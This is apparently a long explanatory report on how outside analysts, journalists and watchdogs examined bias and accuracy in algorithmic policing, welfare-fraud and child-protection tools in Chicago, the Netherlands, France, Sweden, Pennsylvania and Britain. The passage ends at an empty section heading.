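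The data also contradicted what the police had told the public. The police chief, Eddie Johnson, had said that about 1,400 people were responsible for much of the city's violence. The reporters found that the 1,400 people with the highest scores accounted for less than 20 per cent of gun violence in 2016. A police spokesman had said that people came to the department's attention only at scores of 250 and above, but 287,404 people scored that high. The model did have some predictive power. More than a third of the people who scored 500 were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016.

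The strongest evidence on race was about who had a score at all. The Policing in Chicago Research Group's *Chicago Gang Database* (2017), by academics and students at the University of Illinois at Chicago, reported that 56 per cent of the city's Black men in their twenties were in the data, compared with 6 per cent of white men that age. The group's figures for individual neighbourhoods are less reliable, because in some the list contained more young Black men than the census had counted.

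The inspector general's office noted that the racial mix of people with scores matched that of people arrested, but arrests are the same weak benchmark used in Los Angeles. A low score on a list of 400,000 people may have had no consequences. None of the three analyses tested whether the same score meant the same risk for Black and white people, the comparison Northpointe used to defend COMPAS.

One of the best-known findings, Posadas's report that a third of the people on the list had never been arrested, was probably a mistake. It contradicted the police, and the inspector general's office later confirmed that everyone with a score had been arrested. The published data covered only certain kinds of arrest, such as those for violence, weapons and drugs, so a person arrested only for shoplifting could appear never to have been arrested. The university group described its own figure more carefully,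 saying that 57 per cent of people scoring above 250 had no arrest for the four kinds of crime in the data.

### What the evaluations found

The police department had brought in the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to evaluate the programme. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) followed the first 426 people on the list for a year. Some people with equally high scores had not made the list, which gave the researchers a comparison group. The researchers started with 17,754 people linked to a homicide victim and gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in score, age, race and arrest history.

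People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than a matched group of similar people who were not on it. They were 50 per cent more likely to have an officer record a street encounter with them, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though the arrest figure is based on only nine arrests, against five in the matched group. Police told the researchers that officers looked at the list for suspects after a shooting. The list may have helped officers find the right people, or it may have drawn suspicion to people because they were on it, and nine cases are too few to tell which.

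Only 3 of the 405 people murdered in Chicago that year were on the list. Even if the police had saved all three, they would have prevented less than 1 per cent of the killings. The study provides no evidence about racial bias, because the researchers matched the two groups on race.

The Chicago Police Department responded with a press release, *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). It said that RAND had tested an obsolete version and that the fifth was more than three times as accurate. It also said that no version had used race or anything that might indirectly reveal it, such as a person's neighbourhood or "which gang he or she is a member of". The fifth version did use gang affiliation, but the department's statement could still be literally true if the model recorded whether someone was in a gang and not which one. Gang membership still carried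 some information about race, since three-quarters of the people with the gang label were Black, though the label had little effect, at about 4 points.

The inspector general's office found that neither the police nor RAND had ever evaluated versions 2 to 5. The department could therefore dismiss the only evaluation as out of date without having a newer one. The department also did not recalculate its scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so they were out of date.

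Officers also misunderstood the list. One district commander thought that about 95 per cent of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the figure in the police's own data was 16 per cent. Senior staff told the inspector general's office that no outside agency had access to the scores, but the county sheriff did. The Chicago Police Department described the sixth version as purely an "informational tool" to help decide whom to visit with warnings and offers of help, but another directive allowed commanders to use the score when choosing people for tougher prosecution. Officers had also been writing scores into arrest reports since 2015. People who received a warning visit could face harsher charges at their next arrest, even if they had no convictions.

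### Why the list ended

The department told the inspector general's office in August 2019 that it would drop the programme, and did so on 1 November, a month after the federal grant expired. It had made no plan to keep the model running without the grant and the university, and it did not have a copy of the algorithm when it announced the decision.

Money was probably not the only reason the list ended. Hollywood (2024), one of the RAND evaluators, called the models "operationally unsuitable" in the talk *Person-Based Predictive Policing*. A high score did not show why a person was in danger or what an officer should do about it. The police never worked out how to use the sixth version, and eventually stopped work on it and asked RAND to evaluate something else. Hollywood thought the public feared the list partly because people misunderstood the system, which mostly predicted victims. But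 the fear had some basis, since police had used the scores to plan mass arrests.

The ACLU of Illinois welcomed the end of the programme and pointed to years of public criticism and a study that had found it ineffective. Critics may well have made saving the list less appealing. Ziosi and Pruss include racial bias among the findings that preceded the programme's end. But it is not among the six concerns in the inspector general's advisory, which came out in January 2020, after the programme had closed. Outsiders had shown a large racial disparity in who had a score, but there is little sign that this evidence was decisive.

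The warning visits continued, with officers choosing people by other means. Those people could still face the harsher charges.

### How a gunshot becomes an alert

ShotSpotter's microphones are usually on rooftops and lampposts. When several of them pick up a bang, software locates the source by comparing when the sound reached each one. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if the bang reaches one sensor a second before another, the source is about 340 metres closer to the first. Two sensors narrow the source to a curve on the map, and a third is usually enough to pick out a point. The system also uses the angle at which the sound arrives.

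An algorithm then flags bangs that sound like gunfire, and a company employee listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. The employee's job is to rule out fireworks, which are hard to tell from gunshots. In Chicago, the alert appeared on officers' phones and on a screen in the local police district. An analyst there passed it to the city's emergency office, which sent a car.

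Chicago tried gunshot sensors in 2003 but dropped them as too expensive and ineffective. It installed ShotSpotter in parts of four police districts in 2012, and in 2018 signed a three-year, $33 million contract to cover 12 of its 22 districts. These were mostly on the South and West Sides, where most of the city's shootings happen and most of its Black residents live. Police could defend the choice of districts by citing the number of shootings, but the choice also meant that any harm from false alerts would fall mainly on Black and Latino residents.

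### Two counts of alerts

On 29 March 2021 a ShotSpotter alert sent officers to Little Village, a mostly Latino neighbourhood, where one of them chased and fatally shot a 13-year-old boy, Adam Toledo. Prosecutors said that a man with Toledo had been firing at a passing car, so the alert was probably accurate. Ziosi and Pruss report that opposition to the technology still grew. Many opponents thought the danger was that an alert sends armed officers running into a neighbourhood expecting a gunman.

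Five weeks later the MacArthur Justice Center, a non-profit law firm, published a study of the emergency office's records from July 2019 to mid-April 2021. It found that 85.6 per cent of police responses to alerts, more than 40,000 "dead-end" deployments, had not led to a report of any crime. The lawyers submitted the study to a court to support a defendant's request for a hearing on whether ShotSpotter alerts were reliable.

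The city's own watchdog then ran a similar count. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covered January 2020 to May 2021:

| What happened | Number of alerts |
|---|---|
| Police responded | 50,176 |
| Police recorded an outcome | 41,830 |
| Officers filed a report of any crime | 5,504 |
| The report probably concerned a gun crime | 4,556 |
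| Officers documented a stop linked to the alert | 1,056 |
| Officers found a gun during such a stop | 152 |

Officers found evidence of a gun crime in 9.1 per cent of all responses, or 10.9 per cent of those with a recorded outcome. The second figure is probably fairer, because many of the 8,346 alerts without an outcome may have been repeat alerts about a single incident. The emergency office had marked almost the same number of records, 8,379, as duplicates. Among alerts with a recorded outcome, 86.8 per cent led to no crime report, very close to the law firm's figure. The two studies used much the same records, so their agreement shows that the lawyers had counted correctly but does not settle how to interpret the count.

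ShotSpotter said that its system was 97 per cent accurate, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). If so, police were finding evidence of only about one in nine real shootings. That is possible, because a lack of shell casings does not show that nobody fired a gun. A revolver keeps its casings after firing, a gunman can pick them up or fire from inside a car, and officers searching an alley at night can miss them.

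But finding no shell casings does not show that anybody fired a gun, either, because a firework leaves none. If the company counts an alert as correct unless a police force reports a mistake, its accuracy figure will include most of the alerts where officers found nothing as successes. A better test would be to fire guns and set off fireworks at known times and places, and count how many of each the system reports as gunfire.

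The records are also a poor measure of how useful the alerts were. A witness may have called the police about some of the 4,556 gun crimes anyway, in which case the sensors added little. But an alert that leads officers to a wounded person is far more useful than one that leads them to a casing, and both count the same in the table.

### Alerts as a reason to stop people

The inspector general's office also read a sample of 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any alert by number. In ten of them, officers cited how often alerts occurred in the area as a reason for stopping or searching someone. In one case, a man swore at passing officers and gave them the middle finger. They saw something heavy in his hoodie pocket, thought it might be a gun because of the many alerts and gang activity nearby, and patted him down, but he had no weapon.

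If the sample is typical, officers used this reasoning in roughly 190 of the 1,366 reports of this kind, a small number for a city the size of Chicago. The number could be higher, since officers do not always document a stop or give all their reasons. This reasoning is also the clearest evidence of unequal treatment in the review, although the office did not analyse race. An officer can describe a street as having frequent alerts only if there are sensors nearby, so people in the 12 districts could be suspected for a reason that did not exist in the other ten. False alerts would add to the suspicion as much as real ones.

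### The end of the contract

The evidence came too late for the city's first decision on the gunshot-sensor contract. In December 2020, eight months before the contract was due to expire, the city extended it to August 2023. The inspector general's office made no recommendations in its 2021 review, but said the available data did not clearly show the system's value to the police.

Brandon Johnson called the technology unreliable and promised to end the contract when he ran for mayor in 2023. He won, and in February 2024 the city announced that it would stop using the sensors that September. Ziosi and Pruss write that the decision followed investigations that found ShotSpotter inaccurate, found that it worsened the over-policing of neighbourhoods of colour, and linked it to unconstitutional stops. The inspector general's review established less, because it did not measure the sensors' accuracy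 or compare racial groups.

Outside evidence played a clearer part in ending the gunshot sensors than in ending the heat list. The law firm's study gave opponents a simple figure, the city's watchdog backed it up, and Johnson, who accepted their case, was elected mayor and could act on it. But his main public argument was that the technology did not work, and Toledo's death had already turned many people against it. Evidence of racial bias supported the campaign but was not the stated reason for the decision.

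Many aldermen disagreed with Mayor Johnson, including David Moore, who represented a South Side ward. They argued that residents often do not call the police when they hear shots, so without an alert a wounded person might not be found. In September 2024, days before the sensors were due to be shut off, the council voted 33–14 for a measure that would have let the police superintendent keep them. Johnson said the council had no power to do this, and the sensors were shut off that month.

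### Did the sensors reduce shootings?

The aldermen were right that many people do not report gunfire, though the best-known figure relies on ShotSpotter's data. The inspector general's review cites research by Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac (2016), who found that only 12.4 per cent of shooting incidents in Washington, DC, led to an emergency call. If some of the alerts they counted as shootings were fireworks, people reported a larger share of the real shootings.

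Evidence that the sensors made cities safer is weaker. The review also cites Dennis Mares and Emily Blackburn (2020), who found that after St Louis installed sensors, police responded to 80 per cent more reports of gunfire, but crime did not fall significantly as a result. Mitchell Doucette and colleagues (2021) compared 68 large urban counties between 1999 and 2016 and found that the sensors had no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests.

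The second study is relevant to the aldermen's argument because gun homicides should have fallen if the sensors had helped officers reach many wounded people in time to save them. But sensors usually cover only part of a county, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit in the neighbourhoods that had them.

Researchers can estimate the effect of removing Chicago's sensors by checking whether gunshot deaths and police response times changed more in the 12 districts that had them than in the ten that did not. Emergency calls would be a misleading measure. In St Louis, calls about gunfire fell by about 30 per cent after the sensors arrived, perhaps because residents assumed that the police already knew. If people in Chicago started calling again once the sensors had gone, calls would rise even if gunfire had not increased.

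## What has outside analysis of welfare and child protection scores changed?

Outside analysis has had more effect on welfare scores than it had on police software in Los Angeles or Chicago, and the largest effect came from some of the simplest evidence. In 2023 Dutch reporters asked lawyers about the students they had defended against accusations of grant fraud. The answers led to a government apology, refunds for about 10,000 people and a compensation scheme. Journalists who investigated Rotterdam's welfare fraud score examined the algorithm in much more detail, but the city had already stopped using it by the time they published.

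### How journalists got inside Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model, first built by the consultancy Accenture, to give each of them a risk score between 0 and 1. The city treated the top tenth as high risk and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year on average. Some only had to show bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

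The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED wanted to test such a model directly, not just its results. Lighthouse Reports (2023) describes more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to hand over its code. It also supplied the list of variables and its own evaluations, and released the trained model in autumn 2022, when the reporters might have sued.

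Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts showing how each variable was distributed. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, the reporters then found real records in the code of the web page that displayed the charts. The records covered 12,707 people and did not include names or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened and asked the reporters to delete the data, but they decided to do so only after publication. Todd Feathers, a reporter at The Markup, wrote in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) that American agencies regularly cite trade secrets to refuse his requests.

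### Changing one trait at a time

The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, the length of a person's last relationship and 54 judgements by caseworkers. It combined 500 decision trees, each sorting people by up to nine yes-or-no questions. Nobody can read the effect of one trait from such a model, because the effect depends on the answers to the other questions.

The reporters therefore ran two tests. In the first, they scored the real records and compared groups, such as parents and people without children. In the second, they made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Because nothing else differed, any gap had to come from the sex variable. They did the same for the other variables and repeated the tests on artificial records, mostly with similar results.

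The model flagged 2.2 times as many people when everyone's Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to good. It had no variable for ethnicity, but about 20 of its inputs concerned language. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged when only sex changed. Young people also scored higher, and age was the most important input, although the training data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880.

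The difference between the two tests matters most for parents. In the real records, parents were a little more than twice as likely as other people to be flagged. When the reporters changed only the variable for children, people with one child were 1.09 times as likely to be flagged as the average. Most of the gap therefore came from other traits that parents tend to share, and it would probably have remained if the city had deleted that variable.

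The reporters also changed several traits at once, giving everyone in one copy of the data the traits of a migrant mother and everyone in the other those of a single Dutch man. The model flagged more than 26 per cent of people in the first copy, over five times the share in the second.

WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) shows how changing personal traits affects the ranking of an imaginary 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam. He starts at 16,815th on a list where a higher number means more risk. Changing his sex to female adds 4,542 places, having two children adds 2,134, the end of a long relationship adds 3,267, and money trouble adds 1,959. Together, these changes move the person to about 28,700, above the cut-off at 27,000. The example is not typical, since sex alone changed the average score by only 0.02. A small change in score can move someone many places if many people have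 similar scores, and the model may have treated this person's other traits differently after the change of sex.

### What the Rotterdam test could not show

Without the outcomes of the investigations, the reporters could show that the model flagged women more often, but not whether women had broken the rules more often or whether the model wrongly flagged women more often. Chouldechova's formula requires each group's base rate, which the city refused to provide.

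Even complete outcome data would have been a poor guide, because the city had chosen some people for investigation at random and others after anonymous tips or in themed checks, such as one on all the men in a postcode. If tips mostly concerned women and uncovered breaches more often than themed checks did, the data would make women look more dishonest than they were. The records also grouped honest mistakes with deliberate fraud, although Rotterdam itself said that many breaches happened because recipients did not understand their duty to report small changes at once.

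The model was also weak. Rotterdam's evaluation found it 50 per cent better than random selection. Random checks found a breach in about 21 per cent of recipients, so if the evaluation measured the share of checks that found a breach, roughly 32 per cent of the people the model flagged had broken a rule.

### Why Rotterdam stopped

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions from its own tests. It had changed the selection of variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. It concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The city never ran a bias test that was included in the model's code, though it ran similar ones.

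Braun and colleagues report that the city suspended the model after internal assessments found bias it could not remove, while WIRED attributes the suspension to a critical external review for the Dutch government. These accounts are compatible, and bias was a main reason in both. The journalists published their analysis in March 2023, more than a year after the suspension, so it cannot have caused the decision. It made public what officials already knew. In 2021 a city councillor, Richard Moti, had still insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output". The city said it was designing a fairer replacement but would not share the details.

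### The lawyers' survey about student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and some claim it while still living at home. From 2012 the Education Executive Agency (DUO) used a simple points system to rank students for checks. Vocational students, younger students and those registered close to their parents scored higher. Staff chose students from the ranked list for a home visit. Inspectors sometimes relied on neighbours who said they had not seen the student.

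DUO kept no record of ethnicity, so reporters could not request a breakdown. Three Dutch news organisations, the Higher Education Press Agency, Investico and NOSop3, instead asked 70 lawyers and received information from 32, who had defended students in 376 court cases. In 367 of those cases, or 98 per cent, the student had a migrant background, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases*. DUO had lost about a quarter of its cases.

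This was weak evidence about the points system. The lawyers who replied may have had more migrant clients than those who did not, and students who go to court may differ from those who pay the fine. The reporters also had no figure for migrant students' share of all home visits. But these problems could hardly explain all of a figure as high as 98 per cent, and the government could answer the question with data it already held. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, halted the algorithm and ordered an investigation.

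### What the official reviews found

The consultancy PwC confirmed the reporters' main finding, and the government apologised in March 2024. Then Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, matched DUO's files with its own data on where students and their parents were born. It released only totals for groups, so nobody outside could identify a student. Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias, used these totals in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) to compare students with a non-European migration background with students of Dutch origin. Its main figures are for 2014, when the grant covered all types of student:

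| Stage of the checks | Rate for students with a non-European background, as a multiple of the rate for students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The points system labelled them high risk | 2.0 |
| Staff selected them for a home visit | 6.2 |
| They had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 |

The algorithm was responsible for only part of the gap, and an audit of the points system alone would have missed most of the disparity. In the high-risk group, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select students with a non-European background, and in the low-risk group they were 1.8 times as likely. The reviewers found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but they did not investigate how the staff's choices produced the gap. The work instructions may have contributed, since staff excluded student houses from home visits and looked for students registered with relatives.

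The figures do not show whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. If all three ratios describe the same students, the second and third imply that visits to these students found misuse more often than visits to others. DUO could have cited that in its defence, but the findings rested on evidence from the visits, which was sometimes only a neighbour's word. The random sample that might have settled the question was too small. The reviewers found that DUO upheld objections equally often for all groups, which suggests that it handled migrant students' appeals no less fairly than other students'. Between 79 and 85 per cent of the students who objected had a non-European background, so the lawyers' survey had been broadly right.

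Later, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without any data on students' origin. Their software repeatedly split 214,599 students into groups with similar characteristics, looking for groups that the points system treated differently. In one of the three resulting groups, the system rated half the students high risk, compared with 3 and 19 per cent in the other two. National statistics suggested that 41 per cent of that group had a non-European background, compared with 10 and 17 per cent of the others.

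The method could be useful to outsiders who have an agency's files but no ethnic data. But here the software grouped students by the same three characteristics that determined their points, so it was bound to find a group of high scorers. The auditors still needed the national statistics to learn who these students were.

### Refunds and compensation

In November 2024 the government decided to refund all of the roughly 10,000 people whom DUO had fined or whose grants it had reclaimed, at an estimated cost of €61 million. Dutch News' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024) reports that Dijkgraaf's successor, Eppo Bruins, wanted to learn from the child benefit scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Repaying those parents had been slow and complicated.

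Another scheme followed in 2026. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports that students DUO had fined or made to repay could claim €2,000, and another 12,000 students inspectors had only visited could claim €500. The government set aside €80 million, half of it for running the scheme. The minister, Rianne Letschert, accepted that some of the money would go to people who had committed fraud, because indirect discrimination had made the evidence against them unlawful.

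This is the clearest case so far of an authority stopping its use of a system because of a bias that outsiders had shown. The timing helped, because the child benefit scandal had brought down a government in 2021 and a Dutch court had ended SyRI, another fraud detection system, in 2020. Ministers had reason to fear that a small scandal about students would become a large one. The remedy came late for many of the students, since DUO had used the points system for 11 years and expected some individual claims to last until 2030.

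The effects have spread beyond DUO. In June 2026, a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling to deliver public services, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

### France's family benefits score

The French family benefits fund, CNAF, also scores the households it pays, to help local offices decide whose claims to check. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the code for older versions of the scoring algorithm and published an analysis in November 2023. The group found that low income, unemployment, living in a poor neighbourhood and receiving the minimum income benefit all raised a household's score.

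Couturier, in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, a written question by a member of the French parliament, describes how the score worked. Each characteristic had a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89. The program added these up and converted the total into a number from 0 to 1. If it used the standard conversion for such models, called logistic, then

*risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))*

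and a characteristic with a coefficient of 0.89 multiplies the odds by about 2.4. A household with a 10 per cent risk would go to about 21 per cent.

The coefficients show which traits raise a score, but not how many more single parents or disabled people the fund checked as a result. The group could calculate scores for invented families but had no data on real ones to test. CNAF had not measured the effect either, and it confirmed to journalists that it had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

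In October 2024, 15 organisations, including Amnesty International France and a union of lawyers, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul CNAF's refusal to stop using the score. CNAF had not replied to their request to stop, which French law treats as a refusal. They argue, among other things, that the score discriminates by sex because it penalises single parents, most of whom are women. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) announced that ten more organisations had joined the case. It also reported that the coalition had obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects, and had given it to the court in December. The coalition wants the judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose ruling would apply across the union.

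CNAF introduced a new model in January 2026 and published its source code on 15 January, after previously refusing to release the code of a model in use. This was a gain for the campaigners, but their lawsuit concerned the previous model, from 2018. La Quadrature du Net requested the 2018 model's code on 28 January and had received no answer when it next wrote to the court (La Quadrature du Net, 2026). An agency can replace a model before a court rules on it, and campaigners then have to start their analysis again.

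In *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (April 2026), the Défenseur des droits, the national rights ombudsman, criticised the use of targeting algorithms in benefit checks. It called the justification for treating groups differently "approximative" and the evaluation of the effects on claimants deficient. The fund has kept scoring families, so up to that point the campaign had gained only a published model and official criticism.

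### Sweden's sick-child benefit

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning from 2013 to choose which claims to investigate for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. It refused to give journalists details of the model, arguing that this would help people cheat. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet instead got their data from the Inspectorate for Social Security, another official body, which had collected it for a critical review in 2018.

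The data covered about 6,000 people whose claims the agency had investigated in 2017, most chosen by risk score and some at random. This was better evidence than the Rotterdam records because the random sample showed how often people in each group made wrong claims, so the journalists could compare the model's errors as well as its flags. In November 2024 they reported that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without a degree, and that it wrongly flagged these groups more often. It was also poor at catching men and high earners who had made wrong claims.

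The agency said the system complied with Swedish law and that anyone entitled to the benefit would still receive it. It had also rejected the inspectorate's finding in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally. So the first official finding changed nothing, although it drew on much the same data.

The privacy regulator, IMY, began an inspection in June 2025, after the newspaper reports. The welfare agency stopped using the risk profile during the inspection, and in November IMY closed the case without deciding whether the model had broken the law. The agency told the trade publication Computer Weekly that it had no plans to bring the profile back, partly because employers now sent it data on absences. The journalists' work probably set off the events that ended the system, but the agency never conceded that the model was biased.

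### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare department knew about these scandals when it designed Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications that needed a closer look. The model scored new applicants, not people already receiving benefits, using 15 characteristics that did not include nationality or sex. The city chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, hired outside consultants to check it and consulted academics. The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, was also consulted and opposed the project.

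The first version, trained on about 3,400 past investigations, wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The city then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose investigators had found problems with 60 of 100 migrant applicants and 40 of 100 Dutch ones. Giving each migrant with a problem a weight of 0.83 and each migrant without one a weight of 1.25 makes the two weighted totals 50 each. Reversing the weights does the same for the Dutch applicants. The model then learns from data in which the two groups are equally likely to have a problem.

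On past cases this reduced the bias. But when the city piloted the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, without being more accurate. The city dropped the project that November.

Reweighting assumes that the difference in the old files came from whom investigators had chosen to check. If part of that difference was real, the correction goes too far. New applicants may also differ from old ones. A pilot of 1,600 applications is small, because each comparison depends on the wrongly flagged people in one group, who may number only a few dozen, so some of the reversal could be due to chance.

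Outside scrutiny shaped this project from the start, but the city ended it because of its own pilot. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw had access to the model and the results, and published their analysis in June 2025, long after that decision. The Participation Council had objected to scoring applicants at all, so a successful pilot would not have answered its objection.

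### The child welfare score in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, the tool gives the family a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from the home within two years. A call screener sees the score and decides whether to send an investigator, but the highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrules it.

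Because the tool predicts removals, it can repeat the bias in past official decisions, as a model trained on arrests can. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks described another source of bias in the county's data, which came largely from public services. The files include a poor parent who gets drug treatment through a public programme but not a rich parent who pays a private clinic.

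In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group used county data to examine the tool's design. They argued that technical choices had worked as hidden policy. For example, a family received the score of its highest-scoring child, which counts against large families. If each child had an independent 10 per cent chance of a high score, the chance of a high-risk label would be 10 per cent for a family with one child and 34 per cent for a family with four. Siblings' scores are related, so the real difference would be smaller. The researchers found that the tool labelled a larger share of Black households as high risk than of other households. They also objected to its use of jail and mental health records, since some of these could count against a parent indefinitely.

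*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, compared the county's actual decisions with those the tool would have made alone. Under the tool alone, the rate of investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The gap was 9 points when screeners made the decisions using its score.

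County officials called the first figure hypothetical, because the tool never decides alone and staff can override it. That is a fair reply to the claim that the tool caused a 20-point gap, but in making it the officials also concede that staff are correcting the tool. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found some evidence that screeners can do this. When a technical fault produced wrong scores for a time, screeners were less likely to follow a score if it was wrong, even though they could not see the error.

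The county's stronger defence is a comparison with the period before the tool. In a 2019 evaluation for the county, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University found that the tool moderately improved decisions about which children to investigate and reduced the racial gap in the share of families for whom the county opened a case. Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan also found that racial disparities fell after the county introduced the tool. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had helped to build the tool, so they had an interest in the result.

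These findings can all be true. The score may be more unequal than the screeners' decisions, while screeners who see it make more equal decisions than they did before. Critics and the county might still disagree about whether that is an improvement. A racial gap narrows if the county opens fewer cases on Black families or more on white families, and a parent who thinks the agency investigates too many families would not welcome more cases.

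The county has kept using the tool despite the criticism, even after the Associated Press reported in January 2023 that civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were looking into whether it discriminated against families with disabilities.

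## What happens when an authority accepts that its system is biased and keeps using it?

Allegheny County kept its tool while disputing that it was unfair, but the British government accepts that its face recognition software is biased and police still use it. In December 2025 the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing in England and Wales, published laboratory tests of the software, which police use to search their national database of custody photographs. At some settings it wrongly matched Black and Asian people far more often than white people.

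Government scientists measured this bias, while outside journalists found out that police chiefs had known about it for more than a year. The chiefs had greatly reduced it for a month before going back to the old setting.

### Three uses and a threshold

British police use face recognition in three ways. The most common is retrospective. After a crime, officers take a face from a security camera, phone or doorbell video, and a trained operator compares it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests.

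Live facial recognition, which Brazil's police also use, checks passers-by against a watchlist, often from a camera on a van. POST, the office that advises Parliament on science, reported that 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it in March 2026. The third use of facial recognition is on officers' phones, as in South Wales, where officers disproportionately scanned ethnic minority people.

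In all three, the software scores how alike two faces are and reports a match only above a chosen threshold. A high threshold misses suspects, and a low one produces false matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the full account of the tests, gives error rates for the database's software at five thresholds. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the person they are looking for is in the database in 600 of them and absent in the other 400. At the laboratory's rates, the results would be:

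| Threshold | Right person found (of 600) | Somebody wrongly matched (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 551 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 584 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 594 | 11 |
| 0.75 | 597 | 52 |
| 0.70 | 599 | 130 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 33 more suspects and adds one false match. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 finds two more suspects and adds 78 false matches. The software cannot determine which of these trade-offs is acceptable, because that depends on how bad it is to miss a suspect compared with investigating the wrong person.

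### What the laboratory found

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers to search about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. The volunteers were actors and extras from agencies and some teenage police cadets. The database contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, so any match in those was false.

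When the right face was there, the software was excellent. With no threshold at all, it put the correct photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The bias appeared when the right face was absent. These are the shares of such searches that returned at least one wrong person:

| Person in the search image | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% |
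| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The 9.9 per cent for Black women means that, at that threshold, about one in ten police searches for a Black woman who is not in the database will suggest somebody else. It does not mean that police misidentify a tenth of Black women. The estimate comes from only 60 women, each photographed about ten times, and the laboratory's margin of error puts the true rate between roughly 5 and 15 per cent. Even 5 per cent is far above the rate for white women.

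The figures for Black people as a group do not show the large difference between men and women. Black men had a low rate at a threshold of 0.80. The rate at that threshold also differed by age. It was 5.2 per cent for people in their twenties and 0.1 per cent for those over 41.

A false match harms the person whose custody photograph the software returns. The risk therefore falls on people the police have arrested before, and enforcement bias helps to decide who they are. The laboratory found that the person wrongly matched usually has the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the search image. It also estimated who would wrongly come top of the list if the search images had the same mix of people as recent arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9 per cent of these errors, although they were about 1 per cent of people arrested. White men would be 29 per cent, although they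 were 69 per cent of those arrested.

At the stricter threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false matches for any group, but it still performed unequally, finding 98 per cent of Asian volunteers, 91 per cent of white volunteers and 87 per cent of Black volunteers. Missing a suspect does not put an innocent person under investigation, though it may leave a victim's case unsolved.

The police database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, so the software has many more chances to find a lookalike, and false matches should be more common in real searches. But the gap between groups may be smaller. The test database had 30,000 photographs each of Black women and white men. If the police database has the same mix as recent arrests, it has roughly 190,000 photographs of Black women and 13 million of white men, so the number of potential lookalikes grows far more for white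 men.

### The stricter threshold that lasted a month

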